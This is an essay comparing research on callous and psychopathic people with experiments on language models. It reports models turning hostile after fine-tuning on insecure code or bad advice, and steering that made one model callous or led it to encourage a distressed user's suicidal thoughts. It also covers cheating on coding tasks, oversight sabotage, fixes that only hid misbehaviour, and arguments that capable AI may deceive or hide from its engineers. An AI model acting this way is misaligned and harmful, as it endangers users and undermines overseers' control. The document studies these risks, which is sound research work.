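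Most children who need treatment cannot change families, so therapists usually work with the children's existing parents. In 2023 Perlstein and colleagues combined 60 studies of treatment for disruptive behaviour, with 9,405 participants whose average age was ten. They asked whether callous children behave better after treatment, and whether they become less callous.

Behavioural symptoms fell by 1.08 standard deviations in callous children and 1.01 in other disruptive children, so therapists have little reason to give up on callous children. But the callous children behaved much worse before treatment, and they still behaved worse than the others afterwards. Some of the improvement in both groups may also have nothing to do with treatment. Parents tend to seek help when a child's behaviour is at its worst and might have improved anyway, and many of the studies had no untreated group for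 comparison.

The callousness itself hardly changed. The average reduction was 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.20, so there may have been no effect. Treatments that worked on parenting reduced it by 0.21, enough to move a child from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. That change is small but could matter across thousands of children. Higher-quality studies found a reduction of 0.26, so poor methods probably don't explain the whole effect. However, the reductions appeared in parents' reports, and parents who have spent months in therapy with a child may be inclined to see improvement.

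### A programme built on warmth and reward

These small effects might mean that callous traits are hard to change, or that the treatments suited a different kind of child. Standard parent training relies partly on discipline, such as time-out. Parents of callous children tend to find time-out less effective than other parents do, but they find rewards just as effective. This fits the laboratory evidence that callous people learn poorly from punishment.

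Kimonis, Fleming and colleagues (2018), in *Parent-Child Interaction Therapy Adapted for Preschoolers with Callous-Unemotional Traits*, therefore changed an existing programme. In the standard version, a therapist behind a one-way mirror watches parent and child play and coaches the parent through a headset. Parents learn to describe and praise what the child does, and later to use time-out consistently. In the adapted version, therapists also coached parents to be openly affectionate, and added tokens that the child could earn by obeying and being kind. In the final sessions, parents used stories and role play to teach the child to notice when someone was sad or frightened and to respond helpfully, with rewards for doing so.

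Twenty-three Australian families with a callous, badly behaved child aged 3 to 6 took part for 21 weeks. Parents reported better conduct, less callousness and more empathy, and the effects ranged from 0.7 to 2.0 standard deviations. Three months later, 75% of the children who had finished no longer had clinically serious conduct problems, compared with 25% of those who had dropped out. These effects are far larger than the averages in the meta-analysis, but the study had no comparison group, and families who drop out often have more problems to begin with.

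Fleming, Neo and colleagues (2022) then ran a randomised trial with 43 families, reported in *Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits*. They gave 22 families the adapted programme. The other 21 got the standard one, with weekly phone calls in place of the sessions on emotion. By the end of treatment, children in both groups behaved better and were less callous, and neither programme did better. Over the next three months, the improvements in conduct faded more in the standard group.

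The extra warmth, rewards and emotional lessons therefore seem to have made good behaviour last longer, but not to have reduced callousness more than ordinary parent training did. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. By chance, the children in the standard programme also began with higher callousness scores (39 points, compared with 33). The trial had no untreated group, so it cannot show how much of the fall in callousness was due to either programme.

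Teaching empathy directly has had mixed results. Fleming and her colleagues describe a trial by Mark Dadds's group in which 195 children aged 6 to 16 had parent training, and some also learned to recognise emotions. Among the more callous children, the extra lessons improved both empathy and conduct. Neither better recognition of emotions nor more affective empathy explained the improvement in conduct. The children may have behaved better for some other reason, such as spending more time on a shared task with a parent. Pasalich and his colleagues report that compassion training had no effect on callousness in one trial.

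### Violent adolescents

By adolescence, some callous children have already badly injured people. The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin takes boys who are too violent or disruptive for ordinary juvenile prisons. Punishment can make such boys more hostile, which leads to more punishment. Staff at Mendota try to break this cycle by continuing therapy after an outburst and letting boys earn privileges quickly through good behaviour.

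In 2006 Michael Caldwell and colleagues compared boys with high scores on the youth version of Hare's checklist who had been through the Mendota programme with similar boys from ordinary juvenile institutions. The Mendota boys were less likely to commit violent crimes after release. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups but had not assigned the boys at random.

There is other evidence that callous adolescents can respond to treatment. *Callous–unemotional traits as a cross-disorders construct* lists a study of residential treatment for 248 young male offenders, in which the more callous boys' behaviour improved as much as the others'. It also lists a scheme to keep young offenders out of court, in which callous adolescents failed more often and were more likely to be rearrested within a year. *Identification of treatment elements for adolescents with callous unemotional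 traits* notes that few studies include adolescents and that those which do often have weak designs. Intensive treatment can probably make some very callous adolescents less dangerous, but the outcome measured at Mendota was crime, which does not show whether they came to care about the people they stopped attacking.

### The therapeutic community at Penetanguishene

The most famous study of adult treatment found that the treatment made psychopathic men more dangerous. In the 1960s a maximum-security hospital at Penetanguishene, Ontario, set up a therapeutic community where patients were supposed to develop empathy and responsibility by treating one another. Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992), in *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, traced 176 men who had spent at least two years there. They matched most of these men with untreated men of similar age, criminal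 history and offence, nearly all of whom had gone to prison instead. They used hospital files to score the men on Hare's checklist, then searched police and hospital records covering an average of about ten years.

Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002), in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*, give the results:

| Men | Violent reoffending, untreated | Violent reoffending, treated | Any reoffending, untreated | Any reoffending, treated |
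|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic | 55% | 77% | 90% | 87% |
| Not psychopathic | 39% | 22% | 58% | 44% |

Treated psychopathic men were 40% more likely to reoffend violently than untreated psychopathic men, whereas treatment went with little more than half the likelihood of violent reoffending among the other men.

A popular explanation is that both groups learned the same social skills, but the men who cared about others used them to treat people better, while those who lacked concern used them to exploit people. Two years of intense discussion would teach anyone a good deal about what hurts people and what wins their trust. Robert Hare argued in 1993 that therapy mostly gives psychopaths new excuses and "new insights into human vulnerability". If this is what happened at Penetanguishene, understanding people better made the men who lacked concern more harmful.

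Hare and his colleagues later found something similar among 278 men in English prisons. Of the men with strong interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy, 86% of those who took short courses in anger management and social skills reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of those who didn't. But educational and vocational courses had much the same apparent effect, and it is hard to see how those would teach a man to manipulate people. It also isn't obvious why better social skills would make the men from Penetanguishene more violent rather than better at fraud.

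The programme itself may be a better explanation. Patients could neither refuse to take part nor leave, and they ran most of it with little professional supervision. They had to spend up to two weeks naked together in a "total encounter capsule", where food came through tubes in the walls. Psychopathic patients received LSD, alcohol and other drugs meant to break down their glibness and hostility. Rice and her colleagues recognised that the programme was unsuitable for psychopathic men. Psychopathic patients also spent more time in seclusion and in a disciplinary programme, and men punished more were more likely to reoffend. According to Skeem and colleagues, nobody seems to have checked whether the harmful effect remains after adjusting for those punishments.

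The programme probably did affect psychopathic men and the other men differently, even though the men were not randomly assigned to it. Men who went to hospital surely differed from men who went to prison in ways that the matching missed. But to produce the whole pattern, those differences would have had to make psychopathic men more violent and the other men less so, which is less likely. The result is evidence about nude encounter groups and LSD more than about therapy in general.

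More ordinary treatment has looked less harmful. Skeem and her colleagues followed 871 psychiatric patients living in the community, 72 of whom they classed as psychopathic. With enough outpatient treatment, violence seemed to fall about as much among psychopathic patients as among the others. Patients who kept their appointments may have been less violent anyway, although the researchers tried to adjust for this. They also cite Randall Salekin's 2002 review of 44 studies, in which, across all treatments, 62% of patients improved, but only 25% did in therapeutic communities and 20% in control groups. Some of those studies defined psychopathy so loosely that it included ordinary juvenile delinquency.

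### Changed behaviour and changed motives

A treated offender may stop hurting people because he has come to care about them, or because he has learned that the consequences for himself are too severe. The studies of offenders can't show which, because Rice, Caldwell and Skeem, with their colleagues, all looked at later crime or violence. The adoption studies and the Bucharest trial measured callousness, while Perlstein, Kimonis and Fleming looked at both callousness and conduct.

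Even the studies of callousness mostly measured its outward signs. A parent who fills in a questionnaire about whether a child feels guilty or cares about others can judge only by what the child says and does. This is a particular problem for the programme Kimonis designed, because parents reward their children for responding kindly to distress and then rate how empathic the children have become. Independent observers also watched the children, but they recorded whether the children obeyed.

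Trained kindness may still become sincere. A boy who comforts his sister to earn a token may discover that he likes seeing her cheer up, and her affection may give him a reason to do it again after the tokens stop. Many ordinary children probably learn to say sorry before they feel it. Kindness might grow this way in a callous child too, but more slowly and with more help. However, the boy might learn only that comforting people earns rewards, and he would look just as kind as long as the rewards continued. Developers who train AI systems by rewarding kind behaviour face a similar uncertainty.

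There is stronger evidence that adults can change callous children's conduct than that they can change the children's motives. The best evidence for changed motives is the Bucharest trial, partly because the foster parents had no reason to train children to do well on a callousness questionnaire more than ten years later. But most of those children were under three when they moved into foster care, so the trial mainly shows that good care can prevent callousness. It provides much less evidence about whether anyone can teach concern to a ten-year-old who has none.

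A more direct test would let treated children help someone by giving up something they value, with no tokens on offer and no parent watching. If they helped more often than untreated children, and still did so months later, it would be much harder to explain their kindness as a way of earning rewards.

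## Experiments on language models: do capability and kindness come apart?

The cleanest way to test whether a mind can lose kindness and keep its intelligence would be to remove a person's concern for others, change nothing else, and compare their abilities before and after. Nobody can do this to a person. Brain injuries sometimes come close, but they also damage nearby tissue, and doctors rarely have a record of how kind the patient was before. With a language model, researchers can make a copy, change how the copy treats people, and ask both versions the same questions. They can also undo the change or try a different one.

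These experiments measure whether a model's answers are considerate or harmful. They can't show whether anything motivates the model the way another person's welfare motivates someone kind, so a model's "disposition" here means only a stable tendency to answer in one way or the other.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), this lets the model play many characters by predicting what each would say. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples, or reward the answers that people prefer, until it nearly always plays one character, a helpful and harmless assistant.

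### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole that the user had not asked for. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

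*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two control conditions. Neither fine-tuning on secure code nor fine-tuning on insecure code requested as teaching material had this effect. The second control is more informative because its code was also insecure. The model seems to have responded to whether the examples implied that whoever was answering was a teacher or someone slipping a flaw into a stranger's program.

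Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects had the same effect. When they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on wrong answers about car maintenance and asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank. Good advice on the same subjects had no such effect. The bad advice also made a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training hostile, so the hostility can't come only from safety training wearing off.

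How often the hostile answers appear depends heavily on the model. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, notes that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, later fine-tuned eight other models on insecure code and asked them eight of Betley's questions. The average rate of misaligned answers was 0%, compared with 18% after fine-tuning on bad financial advice.

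### What happens to ability

If fine-tuning had damaged a model's general abilities, its hostile answers would be weak evidence that kindness is separable from intelligence. Domingues and colleagues checked for such damage with their eight models and 13 sets of training examples. Before and after each round of fine-tuning, they measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination, abuse and dangerous advice, and left out any question on the same subject as the training. They also tested the models on science questions, school mathematics and following instructions.

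They report each change in behaviour as a share of the room a model had left to get worse. If r is the rate of bad behaviour, the shift is:

(r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

A model that deceives in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards has moved half of the remaining distance to the worst possible score (0.20/0.40). The table gives averages over all the training sets.

| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
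|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

In six of the eight models, ability changed by less than two points. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, behaved much worse but did nearly as well on the tests as before. For 12 of the 13 training sets, the researchers also fine-tuned a copy on the same requests with good answers. These copies hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the worse behavior.

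The results in the last column are less reassuring. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was just as good at mathematics and science, but it rambled or became incoherent far more often. Domingues and colleagues left incoherent answers out of their behaviour scores, so incoherence doesn't explain the bad behaviour. Still, most of us would say that a person who started rambling in a quarter more of their conversations had lost some of their intelligence.

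The ability tests are also narrow. They use short, clear-cut problems of the kind EVR could still solve when he could no longer manage his own life. None of these experiments tested whether a misaligned model could still carry out a long project in which plans go wrong and other people have to cooperate. The results support a dissociation between conduct and test performance, but harder tests are needed to support the stronger claim that a system can be highly capable in practice and wholly without kindness.

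The two most recently released models in the table, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. Newer models may be more robust, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B changed little because their fine-tuning method didn't reach some of the parts of the network that matter. They also trained each model only once on each set of examples, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

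### Directions for character traits

Researchers can also change a model's character without further training. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. We can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a trait such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space.

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, published *Persona Vectors*, a method for finding such directions from nothing more than a description of the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how it works. The researchers collect some answers that show the trait and some that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

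v = average with the trait − average without it

Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it writes. Suppose the activations had only two dimensions and averaged (5, 2) for cruel answers and (1, 2) for kind ones. Then v, the difference between them, would be (4, 0), and adding half of v would move every activation two units in the cruel direction. Subtracting half of v would move every activation two units in the kind direction.

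Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into simpler features, in this case 2.1 million of them. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, and steered GPT-4o with each in turn. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. Adding the strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the same training had weakened other features, including helpful-assistant features, and that strengthening some of these could also realign a model.

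Models lose some ability when researchers steer them too strongly. Wang and colleagues used the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026), steering with three features worked, but adding two more at the same strength made 75% of the answers on one test unusable.

A gentler method steps in only when it has to. Lu and colleagues recorded three models playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and found the direction that separates the usual assistant from the rest. In one long conversation, Llama-3.3-70B drifted along this direction, away from the assistant, while it answered a simulated user in distress. It ended up encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues then set a limit on how far the activations could drift, which made such answers rarer and, they report, did not reduce the models'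 capabilities. (*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that limits set from English conversations do not carry over to other languages.)

That conversation is a striking case of kindness separating from capability, because the model changed from a considerate assistant to a dangerous one without being retrained, and it kept everything it had learned.

### Good conduct as a bundle

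Training on insecure code affected much more than the models' code, which suggests that models learn good conduct as a whole rather than one rule at a time. The likely reason is pretraining on human writing, in which people who deliberately give strangers bad advice tend to be unpleasant in other ways. A model that has to give bad advice can do it by playing that sort of person. When Wang and colleagues rewarded another OpenAI model for bad answers, references to taking on a "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its written reasoning.

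*Follow the Gradient* describes 2026 research that supports this. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad examples developed much the same internal direction for misalignment. A general change of character also fitted the training examples better and was more stable than a change confined to one subject. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main differences between characters in a Gemma model before and after its training as an assistant, so the model probably learned them from human text. This fits Steven Byrnes's claim that much of the decent behaviour of today's models comes from imitative learning.

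A bundle should also be easy to restore, and in one sense it is. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to completely suppress the misalignment that followed training on insecure code. Therapists who treat callous children have nothing nearly as effective. But Domingues and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which some supposed remedies only hid the problem. The models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when something in the conversation triggered it.

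Different kinds of bad behaviour are also only loosely linked in these models. Wang and colleagues found that models which learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly hostile. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models in which both models gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions at the same rate. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of bad behaviour, most often deception. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but still made the models more discriminatory.

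Honesty, concern for people, respect for rules and similar attitudes change together in a model, while its mathematical ability mostly stays the same. Even a tight link among these attitudes would therefore not tie kindness to intelligence. The link does make it less likely that a model would lose its concern for people and otherwise remain the same well-behaved assistant.

Emergent misalignment is a poor model of psychopathy, though. A person who doesn't care about others has no particular reason to want humanity dead, and most callous people want ordinary things like money and comfort. The misaligned models write more like fictional villains, who are malicious rather than indifferent. An experiment closer to the human case would make a model callous without making it malicious.

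### Making a model callous

In 2026, Cameron Berg and Roshni Lulla ran an experiment on Llama-3.3-70B. Berg is the writer who argued that psychopathy reveals two faults an AI could share, and Lulla is a psychologist at the University of Southern California. They had the model answer 140 items from personality questionnaires, once as a manipulative person and once as a kind one, and looked for the features in the model that differed most between the two roles. They then steered the model with three of these features, labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

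The model's callousness score rose from 1.77 to 3.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, while its cognitive empathy score fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. In invented situations, it was also more willing to exploit people, for example by reporting a colleague's mistake to get ahead. Berg and Lulla conclude that cognitive empathy stayed intact, as it supposedly does in callous people.

The evidence for this is weak because the cognitive empathy score comes from a questionnaire, in which the model rated its own ability to read emotions without having to read any. The drop in that score was also not obviously small by the researchers' own standard. They call the change in the invented situations (0.77 points on the same kind of scale) enormous because it was more than ten times the variation between runs. But five runs of one model vary very little, and the drop in cognitive empathy was also about ten times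 the variation between runs.

Some of the change may have come from disrupting the model rather than making it callous. The steered model endorsed harm in 48% of dilemmas where the harm had no good justification, up from 20%. But when Berg and Lulla steered it in the opposite direction, which should have made it kinder, the figure also rose, to 40%.

They also report that the steered model was no more willing to lie, and suggest that safety training may protect honesty separately. Much of the evidence on lying comes from a game in which the model sees the payoffs of two options and advises another player which to choose. The model gave the same answers in every condition, even when it was told to be deeply Machiavellian and when the researchers swapped the payoffs, so the game can't show that steering left its honesty unchanged.

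In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on extreme answers to personality questionnaires. Training on as few as 36 items changed a model's scores on other questionnaires. Training for psychopathy also raised narcissism and Machiavellianism, which is more evidence that these traits come together. Models trained on all three traits endorsed unjustified harm in 44% of dilemmas, up from 22% before training. But the fine-tuned models had also learned to give very short answers, which made them worse at following instructions and less useful in general, so they are not examples of bad character with ability intact.

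### What a personality test measures in a model

Questionnaires work reasonably well for people because a person who agrees with callous statements is more likely than others to act callously. We can't assume the same is true of a model. A model's pretraining data also includes a lot of text about personality, and the model can easily identify which answers sound good. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites research in which models taking personality tests showed a human-like bias towards socially desirable answers.

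Berg and Lulla's results are a good reason for caution about questionnaire scores. A few sentences telling the model to act as a manipulator raised its callousness score from 1.77 to the maximum of 5. The trained network hadn't changed, so the score measured the character the model was playing at that moment. In another condition, the researchers searched for features with labels such as "narcissistic" and used them to steer the model. This raised its scores for dark traits but made no difference to its choices in the invented situations. A developer who relied on the questionnaire would have seen a change of character that didn't show up in conduct, and could just as easily miss a change that affected how the model behaved.

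Choices in invented situations are better evidence, but they are only text about what the model would do. The most useful tests would give a model that believed the situation was real a chance to gain something by harming someone. Even then, good behaviour could come from concern for the person or from a habit of playing a character who has such concern.

Studies of empathy in models have the same problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several and finds that models tend to do better on cognitive than affective empathy. Whether this resembles psychopathy depends on what counts as affective empathy in something that may feel nothing. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines it as the ability to produce a response that suits the other person's emotional state, which someone can do without sharing that state. Human raters also tend to find longer replies more empathetic regardless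 of content, and *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that the replies people like follow a template.

Examining the model's internal representations avoids some of these difficulties. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model needs some representation of sadness just to recognize that a user is sad, so finding one isn't evidence that the model cares about the user's sadness.

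### A machine that can be hurt

Some researchers at USC think that AI will keep resembling a psychopath until it has something of its own to lose. Crable describes their argument in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* They argue that developers have mostly taught models to predict what people feel and respond with suitable sympathy, which is also how a callous person gets along with others. In their view, a machine has even less to restrain it than such a person, because it can't feel pain or fear death.

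In 2019 Antonio Damasio, who had studied EVR, and Kingson Man proposed giving machines a form of vulnerability. The machine would monitor internal variables that represent its health and try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio adds that an empathic AI must plan as if harm to others were happening to itself. In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science Robotics*. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Giving AI a Sense of Empathy Could Protect Us*, they argued that an AI that knows how it could be hurt could use that knowledge to understand how others are hurt. Damasio has a patent on his idea, but Crable thinks such machines may be some way off.

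The human evidence suggests that vulnerability alone would not be enough to produce kindness. Psychopathic people can be hurt, and most of them look after their own comfort. When callous students looked at pictures of injuries, their reactions were weak only if they imagined someone else being hurt. They lacked a connection between other people's pain and their own reactions.

Damasio's version builds in that connection. But if engineers can make a machine treat harm to others as harm to itself, they have already solved the hard part, and it isn't clear what the machine's own fragility adds. If they simply decide which actions upset the machine's balance, the balance is another kind of reward, and the machine may learn to protect it in ways they didn't intend. For example, a machine that suffers when it sees someone suffer could stop looking instead of helping, as a bystander might walk away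 from someone's screams.

Vulnerability could also make a machine more dangerous. Crable points out that threatening an AI with shutdown might only teach it to avoid detection. A machine with its own health to protect would have a reason to hide from its engineers even if nobody threatened it.

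## What human variation implies for training AI systems

People who worry about AI sometimes hold up psychopaths as a warning: if a clever person can fail to care about others, so could a clever machine. Behind this is a more careful argument, which depends on a similarity between evolution and AI training. Written out in steps, it goes:

1. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants. It did not favour kindness for its own sake.
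2. Kindness arose as a by-product, because caring about others happened to help our ancestors win allies and raise children. In some people it is almost absent.
3. AI training also rewards something other than kindness, namely the right conduct.
4. A system can produce the right conduct without any concern for people.
5. Training may therefore produce a system that is highly capable and has no such concern.

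The word "may" in the last step can be read weakly, to mean that such a system is possible, or strongly, to mean that it is likely, at least if developers do nothing special to prevent it.

The evidence supports the weak conclusion fairly well. Some people with marked psychopathic traits hold demanding jobs, although nobody has shown that they have no kindness at all. Language models can become much more harmful while their scores in mathematics and science hardly change. By Armstrong's reasoning, a human-level machine could probably have any goal that a person has had. Even this conclusion gives developers a reason to test how a system treats people, instead of assuming that a capable system will treat them well.

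Human cases alone don't support the strong conclusion that uncaring machines are likely. About one adult in a hundred is markedly psychopathic by Hare's standard, so if machines were like people, an uncaring one would be unusual. Anyone who thinks uncaring machines are likely has to argue that machines will differ from people in some relevant way, as Nate Soares and Steven Byrnes have both tried to do.

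### Why Soares expects kindness not to carry over

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares rejects the hope that an AI will come to care about people because its trainers reward it for getting on with them. Adopting other people's wishes as their own helped our ancestors win allies, but there are other ways to win them. He suggests that a mind could build up a record of honesty, make its thinking easy for others to read, or merge with its allies. Our ancestors could not do the last two. A program that could prove to its partners what it was going to do would have much less need to care about them.

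Even a mind that adopts other people's wishes could do so in many ways. It might be more or less patient than a person, or notice different kinds of cheating. In humans, such traits suited the groups our ancestors lived in, and Soares thinks an AI with different ones would probably not be kind in any sense we would recognise. It might also have different weaknesses. Power corrupts people in ways we roughly know to look out for, but some other kind of power might corrupt an AI, and nobody would have thought to guard against it.

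Empathy may also depend on the particular way the human brain works. Soares finds it plausible that people imagine other minds using the same mechanisms they use to understand their own, so the thought of someone else's pain can easily become painful. An AI might have no single equivalent of pain and might represent people completely differently from how it represents itself, so the same training could teach it something other than empathy. He compares expecting an AI to resemble humans in this way to someone who knows only about animals expecting every powerful machine to be edible.

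The human evidence on this point is mixed. The callous students reacted weakly only to other people's injuries, so even in a human brain the connection between another person's pain and one's own reaction can be weak. But the autistic boys had difficulty working out what others think and still said they would care about a victim, which suggests that caring doesn't require great skill at this. Language models may also be closer to the human case than the AI Soares had in mind in 2022, because the same network predicts what a user will say and writes the assistant's reply. Nobody knows whether that gives it anything like empathy.

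Soares's last argument is that when minds start to examine themselves, small differences in how they settle inconsistencies could make a large difference to what they end up wanting. Suppose an AI's concern is active only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When it notices that it ignores people who are far away, it could remove the inconsistency by caring about everyone or by giving up caring. Soares compares this to a man who loves sneering at his opponents but has a slight doubt about it. The pleasure is much stronger than the doubt, but after enough reflection he may side with the doubt.

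A mind that already cares about others has a reason to protect that concern, though. Few parents would take a pill that made them indifferent to their children, even if it made their lives simpler. Reflection is therefore most dangerous while a system's concern for others is still uneven and the system does not yet value it.

How likely an AI is to be kind depends heavily on whether kindness needs all the features of human life that encourage it or only some. Suppose there are ten such features, and an AI has an independent 50% chance of sharing each. If kindness requires all ten, the chance that the AI is kind is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If any one of them is enough to produce a little kindness, the chance of that is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. Soares is mostly writing about kindness that people would recognise and be happy to live with, which probably needs many of the features.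 His critics often mean something much smaller, such as a willingness to leave people alone when doing so requires almost no sacrifice.

Soares now rejects that smaller hope too. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky think AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount", according to *Resources for Chapter 5* on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Searching and imitating

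Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; "ASI" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human), he asks how a machine can do anything difficult. A system that founds a company and runs it for years can't be choosing its actions at random, so there must be an explanation for how it finds ones that work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations are realistic.

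One source of ruthlessness in an AI system is what Byrnes calls consequentialism, which means that the system wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that will bring them about. He thinks such a system will be ruthless by default, because the search will use any means that the goal doesn't rule out. If the goal is to make a person happy, forcibly drugging him is an option. If trainers try to teach the system that lying is bad, it may learn instead that getting caught is bad. Byrnes says that people who built such systems before language models became dominant know this from experience. This ruthlessness is closer to psychopathy than the villainous answers of models with emergent misalignment are, because it involves indifference rather than malice.

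The other explanation is imitative learning, which should usually make a system about as decent as the people it copies. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their ability this way, and he considers today's models basically safe compared with the AI he expects later.

Byrnes is still pessimistic because he thinks imitation can't take AI far beyond what people already know. He expects that either language models will stay limited and someone will build a different kind of system that searches, or developers will find a way to make language models search too. In both cases, he thinks the most capable systems will be ruthless unless somebody has learned how to prevent it. He describes a larger group of people worried about AI who put the risk of human extinction between 5% and 50% but do not expect ruthlessness by default.

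An obvious difficulty is that people also search for ways to get what they want, and built a civilisation by doing so, yet most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this to the social instincts that evolution gave people. So "by default" means unless someone builds in something that has the same effect. On this view, ordinary people are evidence that a planner doesn't have to be ruthless, and psychopathic people may show what a planner is like when those instincts are weak.

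Byrnes says only that a solution for machines "probably exists". For all he knows, producing a kind adult may also require a human body, a human community and a childhood at human speed. The Bucharest trial gives this worry some weight, because boys with ordinary human genes became more callous when they grew up without a responsive carer.

The weakest part of Byrnes's case is his claim that there are only two explanations. Readers suggested others, including learning from surprising observations and combining language models with conventional programs. Byrnes replied that if another approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That reply isn't very reassuring, because the field is so young.

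Another reader pointed out that a planner ranks its options by its own idea of what is good, which could include keeping promises or obeying instructions. Such a planner might search hard without being ruthless. But the same reader warned that a long enough search may find plans that look loyal by the system's own measure but aren't, just as an accountant can satisfy every written rule and still cheat.

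### Adding sympathy and the wish for approval

If social instincts keep people from being ruthless, engineers might try to give machines something similar. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that a team has built a ruthless AI that learns roughly as a brain does, and that rival teams are at most a year or two behind. He asks what reward function the team should write. This part of the program determines what the system finds rewarding, as he thinks innate drives such as hunger do in people.

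Byrnes's proposal has two main parts. With "Sympathy Reward", the system gets a reward when it thinks that someone it regards as a friend is feeling good, and a penalty when it thinks the friend is feeling bad. "Approval Reward" is similar, but applies when the other person is thinking about the system itself. Byrnes thinks that in people this develops into a desire to be liked, and later into pride in being a certain kind of person, such as an honest one. He would leave out the reversed versions of both that people have for their enemies, which make them enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

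Sympathy alone would not be enough. A powerful system that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip, or replace people with something that feels more pleasure, because it would care how people feel but not what they want. Byrnes hopes that approval would add respect for what people want, since someone who takes pride in following social norms does not drug people against their will.

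The wish for approval is also dangerous by itself. A system that wanted admiration above all could flatter people, or alter their brains to make them admire it more. In a person, a strong wish for admiration combined with little sympathy would look much like the charming, manipulative side of psychopathy.

Byrnes therefore wants sympathy to be strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that it overwhelms everything else. Some level in between should do some good, but he admits that he doesn't know what that level is.

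Byrnes also worries that people follow norms partly because they might get caught, while a superintelligent system might be certain that nobody would ever find out. He says he is unusually careful about honesty, and that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. But he noticed that he worries about being caught even in lies the other person wouldn't mind, whereas he hardly minds annoying people by openly disagreeing with them. This suggests to him that he is protecting his self-image, and that such pride could persist in an AI far more powerful than people if engineers set it up correctly. The evidence for this is mostly his own introspection, and people with great power over others have often behaved badly.

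The system would also have to recognise whom to sympathise with. It might ignore people, as most of us ignore bacteria, or spend its resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People often avoid thinking about a stranger's suffering because it is unpleasant, and a machine with Sympathy Reward would have the same motive to avoid it.

Byrnes hopes to learn more from human variation. He thinks people differ in personality largely because their innate drives differ in strength. Genes would then be like adjustable settings in a program, and research on personality could help engineers predict what each setting does. The differences between psychopaths and people who give a kidney to a stranger would be useful for this.

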